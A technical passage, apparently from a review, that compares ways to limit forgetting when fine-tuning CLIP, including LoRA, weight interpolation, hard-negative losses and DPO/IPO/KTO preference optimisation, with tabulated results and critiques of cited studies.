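This is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles. The behavioural objective doesn't push them towards right angles, and it doesn't correct the model for mislabelling a dog. Even pairs that the model already ranks correctly keep changing the weights. For example, when the description's scaled score is two points above the caption's, p is still 0.12.

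Some of the weight change from fine-tuning may serve no purpose. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) divides this change into a structured part that lowers the loss and residual noise. The noise comes from estimating each gradient on a small batch of examples, and it accumulates because removing it wouldn't lower the loss. Zur and colleagues used batches of only 12, which makes the estimates noisy, but they didn't measure how much of their models' weight change was noise.

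### Distorted features

Training can also do harm by changing the internal features for some inputs but not others. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this in a model simple enough for a proof. A pretrained feature extractor B turns an input x into features, and a new final layer v, called the head, turns them into the output vBx. A developer can train the head alone (linear probing) or both parts together (full fine-tuning).

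Suppose each input has two coordinates, and the correct output is 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. The pretrained extractor computes a single feature, 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second. This feature is always half the correct output, so the ideal head multiplies it by 2. But the second coordinate is zero in every training example.

Linear probing solves v × 0.6 = 1.2, so the head v is 2 and the model is correct on every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 raises both v and the extractor's first coefficient. The second coefficient gets no gradient because its input is always zero in training. Training stops with v at about 1.02 and the coefficients at 1.18 and 0.8. The input (1, 0) still correctly gives 1.2, but (0, 1) gives 0.81 instead of 1.6.

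Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training does not change the feature for (0, 1), but the head has adapted to features that did change. The proof holds even for infinitely small steps and at every moment of training, so neither a lower learning rate nor early stopping removes the problem in this model.

They then compared the methods on ten datasets whose test images differ from the training images. One trains on sketches and tests on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object. The average accuracies were:

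| Method | Images like the training set | Images that differ from it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A CLIP model trained on ImageNet photographs classified the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R with 70.6% accuracy after linear probing and 52.4% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did better on only two of the ten datasets tested, both of which closely copy the original test images. Even when the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted images, which a developer normally couldn't do, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

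Running linear probing first helps because the head then starts out nearly correct, so fine-tuning changes the features less. The measured distortion was milder than in the theory, though. On a dataset of 17 animal types, the features of familiar kinds of image moved only about 13% further than those of unfamiliar kinds.

Fine-tuning CLIP on Concadia differs in that it adds no new head. The text encoder supplies the embeddings that the image embeddings have to match, and for classification they match well from the start. These results therefore don't predict how much accuracy CLIP should lose on Food101 or ImageNet, but the general mechanism could still apply. Training changes both encoders to suit Wikipedia's pictures and texts, and nothing ensures that the embeddings of a picture of a dog and of "An image of a dog" will still match afterward.

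### A parallel case: teaching CLIP how words combine

The closest parallel to the description preference is work that teaches CLIP to notice how words combine. Pretrained CLIP can prefer "A man bending over a cake with a lot of candles" for a picture in which he bends over a table. Developers address this with hard negatives, which are altered versions of the right text. They might replace words, shuffle pairs of neighbouring words or have a language model write the alterations. The training then adds this loss, where t is the original text and the t_k are the altered ones:

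L = −log( e^s(x, t) / (e^s(x, t) + Σ e^s(x, t_k)) )

With a single altered text, the hard-negative loss is the same as the behavioural objective, with the original text replacing the description and the altered text replacing the caption. But an altered text is usually false, while a Wikipedia caption is acceptable. Training with hard negatives also normally keeps CLIP's original loss, which should protect old abilities better than training on Concadia does.

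They suffer all the same. Oh, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Multi-Modal Capabilities of Pre-trained VLMs for Improving Vision-Linguistic Compositionality*, tested several such models, all based on ViT-B/32, on 11 benchmarks of word combination, 21 of zero-shot classification and 3 of retrieval. NegCLIP here is their own version of a standard method, and FSC-CLIP is the method they propose. Both trained on the same 100,000 images. DAC-LLM trained on 3 million, with texts that a language model had expanded. The average scores were:

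| Model | Word combination | Zero-shot classification | Finding the text for an image | Finding the image for a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 46.1 | 57.1 | 60.0 | 45.8 |
| DAC-LLM | 54.7 | 51.1 | 36.9 | 52.4 |
| NegCLIP | 53.5 | 54.1 | 52.3 | 54.1 |
| FSC-CLIP | 53.5 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

DAC-LLM kept 89% of CLIP's score for classification but only 62% of its score for finding the right text. Classification tasks alone, such as the suite used for Concadia, would not have shown most of the damage.

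The two retrieval columns move in opposite directions, which a text-only term g(t) would produce. When the model ranks texts for one image, a text with a high g can outrank the correct one. When it ranks images for one text, g is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Classification would suffer less, since g is probably similar for all class texts. This is an interpretation. Oh and colleagues didn't look for such a term, and training on clean, caption-like texts may by itself have made images easier to find.

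The FSC-CLIP paper attributes the damage to CLIP encoding an altered text almost exactly as it encodes the original. To separate the two scores, training has to push apart nearly identical embeddings, which disturbs the embeddings of other texts. FSC-CLIP makes three changes intended to reduce this disturbance.

The most elaborate of these is a second hard-negative loss that compares words with parts of the picture. For each word, the program averages the embeddings of the image patches, giving more weight to patches whose embeddings are similar to the word's. It then takes the cosine similarity between the word's embedding and this average, scales it in the usual way, and adds up the results for all the words. Changing one word then affects one term of the sum instead of the whole embedding.

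The other two changes alter the loss itself. Focal weighting multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − q)², where q is the probability the model already gives the right text. With scaled scores of 29 for the right text and 31 for the wrong one, the multiplier is 0.78. Once the scores have swapped, it is 0.014, so examples the model has already learned barely change the weights. Label smoothing lowers the target for the right text from 1 to 0.99 and raises the target for the wrong text from 0 to 0.01, with two texts and the smoothing that Oh and colleagues chose. On its own, a loss with those targets is lowest when the right text's scaled score is 4.6 higher than the wrong one's. If the gap grows beyond that, the loss pushes the scores back together.

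Oh and colleagues measured the effect of each change by leaving some out:

| Hard-negative loss | Word combination | Zero-shot classification | Finding the text for an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole texts only | 54.0 | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Single words only | 51.7 | 55.7 | 61.6 |
| Both | 54.4 | 52.6 | 46.9 |
| Whole texts, with focal weighting and smoothing | 52.8 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Both, with focal weighting and smoothing | 53.5 | 55.3 | 58.2 |

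Most of the recovery comes from focal weighting and smoothing. Applied to the whole-text loss, they recover 9.7 points of retrieval but lose 1.2 points of word combination, and the word-level loss then adds about a point to each. This is encouraging for preference training, because both changes fit the behavioural objective without further modification, and the loss that Zur and colleagues used has neither. Too much of either weakens what the model learns from fine-tuning. Raising the focal weighting exponent from 2 to 5 increased retrieval from 58.2 to 60.2 but lowered word combination from 53.5 to 52.3.

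The remedy prevents only part of the loss. With a CLIP model pretrained on a much larger dataset of 12.8 billion examples, NegCLIP lowered the zero-shot classification score from 63.0 to 59.2, and FSC-CLIP lowered it to 61.1. The text retrieval score fell from 63.8 to 52.1 with NegCLIP and to 56.8 with FSC-CLIP.

### What LoRA restricts

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can limit how the weights change. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, full fine-tuning trains m × n numbers, while LoRA at rank r trains r × (m + n). For a 512 by 512 matrix in CLIP's text encoder, this gives:

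| Rank | Trained numbers | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 65,536 | 25% |
| 128 | 131,072 | 50% |
| 256 | 262,144 | 100% |

Zur and colleagues used a rank of 64, which is not especially small. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288. They also point out that applying LoRA to all the weight matrices approaches full fine-tuning as the rank rises.

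At rank 64, the matrix A in LoRA's correction BA reduces the 512 numbers in the input to 64. A therefore maps at least 448 independent input directions to zero, so LoRA doesn't change the layer's output for an input made up only of those directions. The correction can also change the output in at most 64 independent directions, while full fine-tuning has neither limit.

LoRA's effect also depends on which weights it is applied to. Zur and colleagues applied it only to the attention weights, the four matrices in each layer that control how the parts of an input exchange information. The other two large matrices, which hold two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer layer, stayed frozen. In the text encoder, LoRA at rank 64 trains about 262,000 numbers per layer, compared with the layer's 3.1 million weights. LoRA's better result on Concadia may therefore come as much from freezing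 those two matrices as from low rank.

A translation experiment suggests that this is a real possibility. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA in language models trained to translate. LoRA was applied to all the attention and other linear layers, so it covered nearly the same parts of the model as full fine-tuning, and the two methods caused comparable forgetting. The researchers' own explanation is that the models already translated well and needed to change little, whereas earlier work that found an advantage for LoRA taught code and mathematics. That explanation fits Concadia poorly, because reordering two relevant texts also seems a small change, and LoRA helped a great deal there.

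### Why a low-rank change can still do harm

A correction of rank one is enough to destroy an ability. Suppose a layer distinguishes dogs from cats along a single input direction u, of length 1. The correction W' = −W u uᵀ has rank one, and adding it to W gives

(W + W')u = Wu − Wu = 0

The layer then no longer responds to the direction that separated the two animals, so later layers lose the distinction unless it reaches them by another route. LoRA limits how many directions change, but not which ones or by how much.

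DAC-LLM, a CLIP model fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 4, still lost 23 points in finding the right text for an image. FSC-CLIP scored about the same with LoRA as without it (55.9 and 55.3 on zero-shot classification, 57.3 and 58.2 on finding the text). In these experiments, the loss function and the training data mattered much more than the rank of the update.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of LoRA's damage in language models. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with directions and a strength called the singular value. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the pretrained matrix's existing strong pieces, while LoRA added strong new ones whose directions were unlike any in the pretrained matrix. The researchers call these directions intruder dimensions, which they define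 as those whose cosine with every pretrained direction is below a chosen threshold.

To test whether the intruders cause forgetting, the researchers reduced the intruders' singular values after training. The models got much better again at predicting text like their pretraining data and lost very little accuracy on the new task. Shrinking other directions did not have this effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly. When they trained a LoRA model on several tasks in a row, intruders accumulated and the model tended to forget more of the earlier tasks.

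In most of their comparisons, LoRA still caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, including on tasks that both methods had learned equally well. But some combinations of learning rate and α, a factor that scales the correction, caused more forgetting with nearly the same accuracy on the new task. The intruders also disappeared at very high ranks, such as 2,048 in a model fine-tuned on mathematics. Lowering the rank further is therefore not a reliable way to reduce forgetting. All of these results come from language models, and CLIP's encoders may behave differently.

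### LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same learning rates

The most controlled comparison on CLIP comes from Xia (2026), in *Attention Heatmap Drift in a Contrastively Pretrained Vision–Language Model*, a preprint by the same independent researcher whose satellite-image results appear above. It has not been through peer review. Xia trained ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT's satellite images and on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, using four learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00005 and five random seeds. With two methods and two datasets, that makes 80 runs. LoRA had rank 8 and covered two of the four attention matrices in each layer of the image encoder. Pretrained CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 60.22%. The averages over all learning rates and seeds were:

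| Dataset | Method | Accuracy on the new task | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Recovery percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | 98.96% | 11.28% | 19 |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 96.59% | 45.13% | 75 |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | 88.94% | 8.54% | 14 |
| Pets | LoRA | 70.76% | 58.01% | 96 |

Part of LoRA's 96% recovery on Pets comes from runs that learned almost nothing. At the smallest learning rate, LoRA reached only 19.13% accuracy on the breeds, and its CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed close to the original because the model had hardly changed. Leaving those runs out raises LoRA's average on the breeds to 88%, about the same as full fine-tuning's.

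Comparing each method at its best setting on Pets is fairer, because their accuracies on the new task are nearly equal. LoRA did best at the highest learning rate, scoring 91.91% on the breeds and 51.91% on CIFAR-100. Full fine-tuning scored 91.20% on the breeds at its best setting, but only 5.01% on CIFAR-100. LoRA therefore kept 86% of the model's original CIFAR-100 accuracy, while full fine-tuning kept 8%.

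At the same learning rate, LoRA can change the model much less at first, because its correction is a product of two matrices, one of which starts at zero. This favours LoRA on retention but handicaps it on the new task, so the comparison at equal accuracy deserves more weight than the averages. Xia's follow-up study supports the result of that comparison. On Pets and a dataset of textures, the two methods scored within two points of each other on the new task, and LoRA retained far more.

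These experiments exaggerate what full fine-tuning would do to CLIP in preference training. Xia added a new classifier on top of the image encoder and left the text encoder unchanged. The classifier adapted as the image embeddings changed, but the text embeddings for the CIFAR-100 classes stayed fixed, so zero-shot accuracy could collapse even if the image encoder still distinguished the objects. Kumar and colleagues also predict distortion when the classifier is new and untrained. Zur and colleagues added no classifier, and their learning rate was half of Xia's smallest. Their recovery of 38% under full fine-tuning is low, but about twice either figure in the table.

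LoRA rank made no consistent difference to CIFAR-100 accuracy. In an earlier set of runs on EuroSAT, with one run per setting, accuracy was 40.51% at rank 4, 47.28% at rank 8 and 39.35% at rank 16, compared with 9.43% for full fine-tuning. The differences between ranks could easily be chance, but the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is much larger.

Xia also examined what changes inside the encoder by measuring attention entropy, which is high when the encoder spreads its attention over many parts of the picture and low when it concentrates on a few. Entropy seems to reflect how a model adapted more than how much it forgot. In the preprint, models whose attention stayed broad did keep more of their CIFAR-100 accuracy across runs, with a correlation of 0.61 on EuroSAT and 0.90 on Pets, which suggested that narrower attention might explain forgetting. But in the follow-up, at the settings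 chosen for EuroSAT, LoRA retained about twice as much CIFAR-100 accuracy as full fine-tuning, even though the two methods raised entropy by almost the same amount (0.98% and 0.99%).

### Mixing the old weights with the new

LoRA limits the weights during training. Weight interpolation limits them afterwards, by mixing the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones:

W = (1 − a) × W_old + a × W_new

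Weight interpolation combines the two models' weights as (1 − a) × pretrained + a × fine-tuned, so a = 0 gives the pretrained model and a = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues proposed this for CLIP in 2022 under the name WiSE-FT. PAINT, from the same year, uses the formula to add a task that CLIP does badly, and chooses a by testing both the new task and tasks that the model should keep. Interpolation needs no further training after fine-tuning, and the finished model is no larger or slower than the original. For a LoRA model, interpolating means multiplying the correction BA by a.

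Interpolation can help if, as a increases, the model gains the new preference before it loses an old ability. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the description's score from 0.02 below the caption's to 0.03 above it, and moves the score for "dog" from 0.02 above the score for "cat" to 0.01 below it. If scores change in proportion to a, the description overtakes the caption at a = 0.4, and the label changes from "dog" to "cat" at a = 0.67. Any value in between gives the right answer on both. But if fine-tuning had moved "dog" to 0.05 below "cat", the label would change at a = 0.29, before the description overtook the caption, and no value of a would work. Real scores don't change in exact proportion to a, because the layers of a network are not linear, so a developer has to test several values.

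Oh and colleagues interpolated between pretrained and fine-tuned weights for hard-negative training, in steps of 0.1. At an intermediate value, FSC-CLIP with LoRA scored about 50 on word combination and 58 on zero-shot classification. Pretrained CLIP scored 46.1 and 57.1, and the fully fine-tuned version scored 54.2 and 55.9. Interpolation thus kept about half of the new ability without reducing classification accuracy, while gaining the other half lowered accuracy by about two points. DAC-LLM had a worse trade-off when interpolated the same way. When fully fine-tuned, it scored only half a point higher than FSC-CLIP on word combination and 4.9 points lower on zero-shot classification. Interpolation allows a choice between compromises, but how good they are still depends on the fine-tuning.

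In a larger and more recent test on language models, Abro and Tahir fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested every result on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points, 55 rose by at least three and 41 changed by less. A method that simply pulls a model back towards its original weights therefore also removes those gains.

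Their measure of repair is the share of the lost score that a method restores. If fine-tuning lowers a benchmark from 60 to 40 and the repaired model scores 55, the share is 75%. They calculated a similar share for the gains, and combined these figures with two others (accuracy on the target task, and the share of unchanged benchmarks that stayed unharmed) in a formula that drops sharply if any one is low. They trained the LoRA models separately, at rank 16, and scored them on the same measures:

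| Method | Damage avoided or repaired | Side gains kept | Target-task accuracy kept | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% | 76.4 |
| LoRA | 85.8% | 4.7% | 94.9% | 16.3 |
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% | 83.3 |

LoRA's very low combined score comes almost entirely from the second column, but someone who wants a model to learn one thing and otherwise stay as it was would not count missing side gains as a failure. LoRA avoids more damage than WiSE-FT but keeps slightly less accuracy on the target task. For a preference like the one for descriptions, where the aim is to leave everything else alone, the two methods look roughly equal on this evidence.

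DG-Hard, Abro and Tahir's own method, aims to remove only the noise. It takes the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained versions of each matrix, splits it into rank-one pieces and deletes those whose singular values fall below a cut-off. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median singular value. DG-Hard's advantage over WiSE-FT is mainly that it keeps more side gains, because the difference in how much damage the two methods repair is within the reported uncertainty of about five points.

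The same cut-off would not change a typical LoRA model. In a rank-64 correction to a 512 by 512 matrix, at least 448 of the 512 singular values are zero, so the median is zero and the whole correction survives. The damage that Shuttleworth and colleagues found in LoRA models came from strong new directions, which DG-Hard is designed to keep. A developer would have to find and weaken those directions separately.

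## Keeping the model close to its original answers

LoRA and weight interpolation limit how far the weights move, which controls the model's answers only indirectly. A developer can also limit how far the answers themselves move. The training loss then depends on how much the new model's outputs differ from those of a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the pretrained model. This technique, called preference optimisation, comes from work on models that write text. Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024) adapted it to CLIP in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*.

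Their main experiment dealt with misleading words in pictures. If someone writes "cat" on a picture of a dog, CLIP may label the picture as a cat. The researchers trained CLIP to prefer the text that names the object over the text that names the written word. Accuracy on such pictures rose by about 20 points on average, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell modestly. It is less clear how much the reference model helped keep that drop small.

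### CLIP as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. Afzali and colleagues treat the image x as the situation and the choice of one text y from a fixed list as the action. The policy is then the softmax already familiar from zero-shot classification:

π(y | x) = e^s(x, y) / Σ e^s(x, y_i)

The score s is the cosine similarity divided by a temperature τ. A τ of 0.01 is equivalent to CLIP's usual scaling factor of 100. The reference model's policy, π_ref, never changes.

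The methods start from the goal of maximising the reward r that the policy earns for choosing texts people prefer, minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. A larger β penalises moving away from the reference more heavily. One can train a separate model to predict the reward and then maximise this objective by reinforcement learning, but this is slow and often unstable.

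Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both steps. The best policy for the two-part goal satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

A policy therefore implies a reward. DPO combines this with a standard model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers text y_w to text y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The unknown term cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is β times the policy ratio:

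h = log(π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)) − log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

The policy ratio measures how much further the new model leans towards the preferred text than the pretrained model did. It is zero when training begins. DPO's loss for one pair is

−log σ(βh)

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the same ratio but gives it a target, because DPO can overfit its preference data:

(h − 1/(2β))²

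For CLIP the ratio has a simple form. The softmax denominators cancel, so h is just the change in the gap between two scores. If the text encoder T is frozen, only the image embedding I(x) can move, and

h = (1/τ) × (I(x) − I_ref(x)) · (T(y_w) − T(y_l))

For the dog picture with "cat" written on it, suppose training raises the cosine with the dog text from 0.24 to 0.26 and lowers the cosine with the cat text from 0.27 to 0.25. The gap goes from −0.03 to 0.01, a change of 0.04, so h is 4 when 1/τ is 100.

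### How hard each loss pushes

For both losses, a training step moves the image embedding in the direction T(y_w) − T(y_l), towards the preferred text and away from the other. The losses differ in the weight they put on that step. Leaving out constant factors, it is σ(−βh) for DPO and 1/(2β) − h for IPO. With β = 1, this gives:

| h | DPO weight | IPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
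| 1 | 0.27 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −2.5 |

DPO's gradient shrinks but never changes sign, so the gap can keep growing slowly for as long as training lasts. With IPO, the gradient reaches zero when the gap hits its target and reverses if the gap goes past it, which pulls the embedding back.

Afzali and colleagues describe the fading weight as a mechanism that keeps the model close to the reference. This is true but incomplete, because the weight also fades in the behavioural objective, which has no reference model. At β = 1, DPO's loss differs from the behavioural objective only in subtracting the gap that the pretrained model already had.

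The subtraction changes which pairs get the most weight in training. Suppose pretrained CLIP scores a description five points below its caption. Once training has closed three of the five points, the caption still leads by two, but DPO's weight has fallen to 0.05, while the behavioural objective's weight is 0.88. If the description instead starts five points ahead, the behavioural objective's weight starts at 0.007, so the pair has almost no effect on training under that objective. DPO's weight starts at 0.5, so training pushes the scores further apart.

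DPO thus spreads the change more evenly over the pairs, which prevents very large changes on a few of them. But it also changes pairs that need no correction and may leave badly ranked ones in the wrong order. This could be a disadvantage on Concadia, where pretrained CLIP already ranks about half of the pairs correctly.

### Other texts and other images

DPO and IPO share a limitation with the behavioural objective. The softmax denominators cancel in h, so both scores can fall by the same amount, below those of other texts, without changing h.

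Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) differs here. It needs no pairs, only single texts with a label of desired or undesired. For each text it computes

r = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

and compares r with a baseline z, which is β times the policy's average divergence from the reference. The loss is 1 − σ(r − z) for a desired text and 1 − σ(z − r) for an undesired one, and each kind can have its own weight. The probability π(y | x) depends on the whole list, so if both scores collapse, the desired text's probability collapses as well and its loss rises. KTO also gets two training examples out of each preference pair. In the CLIP experiments it did best of the three when data were scarce, while DPO did worst.

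These losses use only images from the preference data. In the misleading-words task, every one of those images has a word written on it, so the loss never includes an ordinary photograph of a dog. The reference model limits how far the answers move on the images with words, but it affects answers on ordinary photographs only indirectly, because the fine-tuned model uses the same weights for both kinds of image.

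Afzali and colleagues therefore added a penalty on a second set of images, which are clean. For each one, the penalty is the KL divergence

Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

and the total loss is the preference loss plus λ times the average penalty. The new model's probabilities do the weighting here, whereas the version of KL divergence given earlier weights by the pretrained model's. The penalty is therefore harshest on new, confident answers that the pretrained model considered unlikely. In the earlier dog example, where CLIP gave "dog" 88% and "cat" 12%, lowering the dog text's cosine by 0.01 costs 0.08, and lowering it by 0.03, which changes the label, costs 1.01.

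They give a further reason for the penalty, based on the ratio of each text's new probability to its old one. If the preferred text's ratio is 1.2 and the dispreferred text's is 0.4, a small change to the dispreferred ratio alters DPO's loss three times as much as an equal change to the preferred one. They conclude that training mainly suppresses the dispreferred text. The calculation is right, but it depends on measuring change in probabilities. DPO pushes the preferred text's score up as strongly as it pushes the dispreferred text's score down.

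Varying λ produced the expected trade-off. After training on Food101 pictures, the researchers tested the model on SUN397, a dataset of scenes. A large λ improved accuracy on clean scenes and lowered it on scenes with misleading words, and a very small λ did the opposite. The dog-picture experiment of Ghiasvand and colleagues is better evidence that such a penalty can protect old abilities, because it compared versions with and without a penalty at equal success on the new preference.

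There is also a little evidence about the reference model itself. *AdPO* (2025) applies preference optimisation to the image encoder of a model that answers questions about pictures, to make it resist deliberately distorted images. In its comparison, SimPO, a variant with no reference model, scored 68.1 on clean images and 30.7 on distorted ones. IPO, KTO and a relative of DPO scored 69.2 to 70.1 on clean images and 32.0 to 32.6 on distorted ones. *AdPO* suggests that the missing reference model may be the reason for SimPO's lower scores, but the differences are small and SimPO's loss differs from DPO's in other ways too.

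A penalty can only protect the answers it is computed on. For the description preference, computing it on a list of class names would help preserve zero-shot classification, but it would not prevent a general bonus for texts in the style of alt text. Preventing that bonus would require a list of full sentences, such as captions and descriptions of other images, on which the new model should still agree with the old one about which texts are relevant.

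### Results on misleading words

Afzali and colleagues trained on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and 130,000 images. They added a wrong class name to each picture, then made the true label the preferred text and the wrong name the dispreferred one. They tested on eight other datasets, each with a clean version and a version with misleading words added to the images. On the altered images, pretrained CLIP averaged 31.31%, PAINT (the interpolation method) 46.31%, and CLIP trained with KTO 51.74%.

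They took PAINT's results from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* rather than rerunning PAINT, so training data and settings may account for part of the difference. That paper's own method leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and inserts a learned token before each class name.

The cost on clean images varied a good deal between datasets. These are the accuracies for six of the eight, plus ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images for ImageNet's classes:

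| Test | CLIP, clean | KTO, clean | CLIP, altered | KTO, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 87.35 | 85.41 | 58.95 | 81.02 |
| Cars | 58.72 | 57.76 | 21.02 | 37.04 |
| Aircraft | 18.99 | 17.27 | 10.83 | 15.59 |
| Textures | 44.57 | 40.74 | 25.53 | 40.33 |
| Scenes | 61.74 | 62.52 | 34.02 | 59.01 |
| Satellite images | 42.98 | 46.26 | 4.86 | 36.94 |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.21 | 53.17 | 33.23 | 50.35 |

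Recovery on the first six ranges from 91% for aircraft and textures to 108% for satellite images, and averages 98%. Pretrained CLIP scores 4.86% on the altered satellite images, below the 10% expected by chance with ten classes, so it was mostly classifying them by the word.

The last row of the published table compares one of the three new models, usually the best, with a strong baseline in each column, so its differences should not be read as changes from pretrained CLIP. For textures, the row shows a fall of 1.87 points from PAINT's 42.61, but the fall from pretrained CLIP is 3.83. For ImageNet, it shows a fall of 8.68, but the baselines were tested on a different set of images. On the same images, DPO's fall is only 0.41. The largest clean-image deficit outside ImageNet is on flowers, where KTO scored 59.10, 5.63 points below the baseline.

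The choice of loss also mattered. IPO lost about 5 points on cars and 6.6 on ImageNetV2, while KTO lost about 1 point on each. DPO scored highest on clean satellite images (49.33) but below KTO on the other five datasets in the first six rows.

Artificial text on images is easy to produce but may differ from real writing, so the researchers also tested on three small collections of photographs with real misleading labels. The averages were 46.8% for pretrained CLIP, 55.0% for PAINT, 64.5% for Defense-Prefix, 65.4% for DPO, 66.3% for KTO and 67.5% for IPO. Preference training clearly carried over to real writing, but its lead over Defense-Prefix is small. The average weights the three collections equally, although they contain 171, 110 and 1,000 photographs. On the collection of 110, Defense-Prefix beat all three preference-trained models.

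### A preference with an adjustable strength

A developer can train a single matrix W on top of the two encoders instead of retraining the encoders themselves. W multiplies both the image embedding and the text embedding, so the score becomes

I(x)ᵀ WᵀW T(y) / τ

The singular value decomposition of W is UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions in the embedding space, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds one singular value for each. U cancels in WᵀW, so WᵀW = VΣ²Vᵀ. The layer therefore multiplies each direction's contribution to the score by the square of its singular value. A direction with a singular value of 0.9 keeps 81% of its contribution.

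After training, Afzali and colleagues raise every singular value to a power t:

W_t = UΣᵗVᵀ

Changing t requires no further training. At t = 1 the layer is the trained one. At t = 0 every singular value becomes 1, so W₀ᵀW₀ is VVᵀ, the identity matrix, and the similarities are exactly those of the original CLIP. Values between 0 and 1 give a weaker preference, and negative values reverse what training did. If a direction's singular value is 0.9, its contribution is multiplied by 0.81 at t = 1 and by 1.23 at t = −1.

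For the misleading-words task, the researchers varied t from −2.0 to 1.2. The model favoured the object at high values and the written word at low values. Improving either reading or object recognition worsened the other, so the choice of t sets the balance between them. They infer that CLIP's embeddings encode the two abilities in linearly separable directions.

They then used the layer to reverse CLIP's judgement of gender. The 24,000 images show men and women in various activities and occupations, and the texts have the form "The man is" or "The woman is" followed by the activity. Only W could change during training, and the preferred text named the right activity and the wrong gender. The penalty used neutral texts beginning "The person", so that the model would still recognise the activity.

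It may seem odd that rescaling directions can reverse an answer, since the squares of the singular values are never negative. It works if some directions favour the right answer and others the wrong one. With invented numbers, suppose that for a picture of a man one direction contributes 0.10 to the lead of "The man is" and another contributes −0.08, so the text leads by 0.02. If the trained layer multiplies these contributions by 0.8 and 1.2, the lead at strength t is

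0.10 × 0.8ᵗ − 0.08 × 1.2ᵗ

This value is 0.02 at t = 0, zero at about t = 0.55 and −0.016 at t = 1. A comparison between two activities would stay the same if it depended on other directions whose singular values are 1.

As t rose from 0 to 1, the model's gender predictions reversed while its accuracy on the activities stayed about the same. At an intermediate value, t*, it predicted men and women equally often. The researchers also tested image retrieval, which the training had not included. For "an image of a police", the original CLIP's top ten pictures showed two women and eight men. At t* they showed five of each, and at t = 1 they showed six women and four men.

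That result comes from one prompt and ten pictures, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it. Balanced totals also don't mean that the model judges each picture evenly, because the crossing point can differ between pictures. If the model has lost the distinction at t*, it can no longer tell a correct description of a woman at work from one that calls her a man.

Afzali and colleagues report that the entries of WᵀW differ from the identity matrix by no more than about 0.03, as evidence that the layer did little damage. The change in any cosine can't exceed the norm of that difference, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. But for an embedding of 512 numbers, the matrix has 262,144 entries, and many small ones can add up to a norm far above 0.03. Even a change of 0.03 in one cosine would be enough to change the answer from dog to cat in the earlier example,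 where the margin was 0.02. Accuracy on unrelated tasks would be more informative, but for the gender layer they report only activity recognition and retrieval.

*Making AI Vision Systems Fairer and More Robust* (2025), a summary from L3S, the German research centre where some of the researchers work, goes further, stating that the method can reverse biased concepts "without affecting performance on other tasks". The gender experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, and the misleading-words model lost accuracy on textures, aircraft and pets.

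### How much the reference model explains

To support their claim that preference optimisation preserves old knowledge, Afzali and colleagues measured how far models trained on misleading words diverged from pretrained CLIP on clean images, using KL divergence. Models trained with DPO, IPO and KTO diverged less than those trained with ordinary cross-entropy. With IPO, changing β also changed the divergence, as the formula predicts.

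The comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers measured divergence on the same kind of clean images that the penalty uses, so a low value partly shows only that training reduced the penalty as intended. They don't state whether the cross-entropy model had the same penalty. If it didn't, the advantage may come from the penalty and not from DPO, IPO or KTO. All experiments used a single random seed, a serious limitation given how widely Zur and colleagues' runs differed under full fine-tuning. The models may also have learned the new preference to different degrees.

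The training settings raise further doubts about the explanation. IPO ran with β = 0.01, which sets its target at h = 50. Because CLIP multiplies cosines by 100, the gap between two cosines would have to change by 0.5 before IPO's push reversed, over ten times the change in the example with the dog and the written word. That reversal, which is IPO's distinctive feature, can therefore hardly have played a part. The clean-image penalty had a weight of 1 for DPO but only 0.01 for IPO and KTO. KTO still kept more clean accuracy than DPO on most datasets, so a strong penalty can't be the main reason for KTO's good retention.

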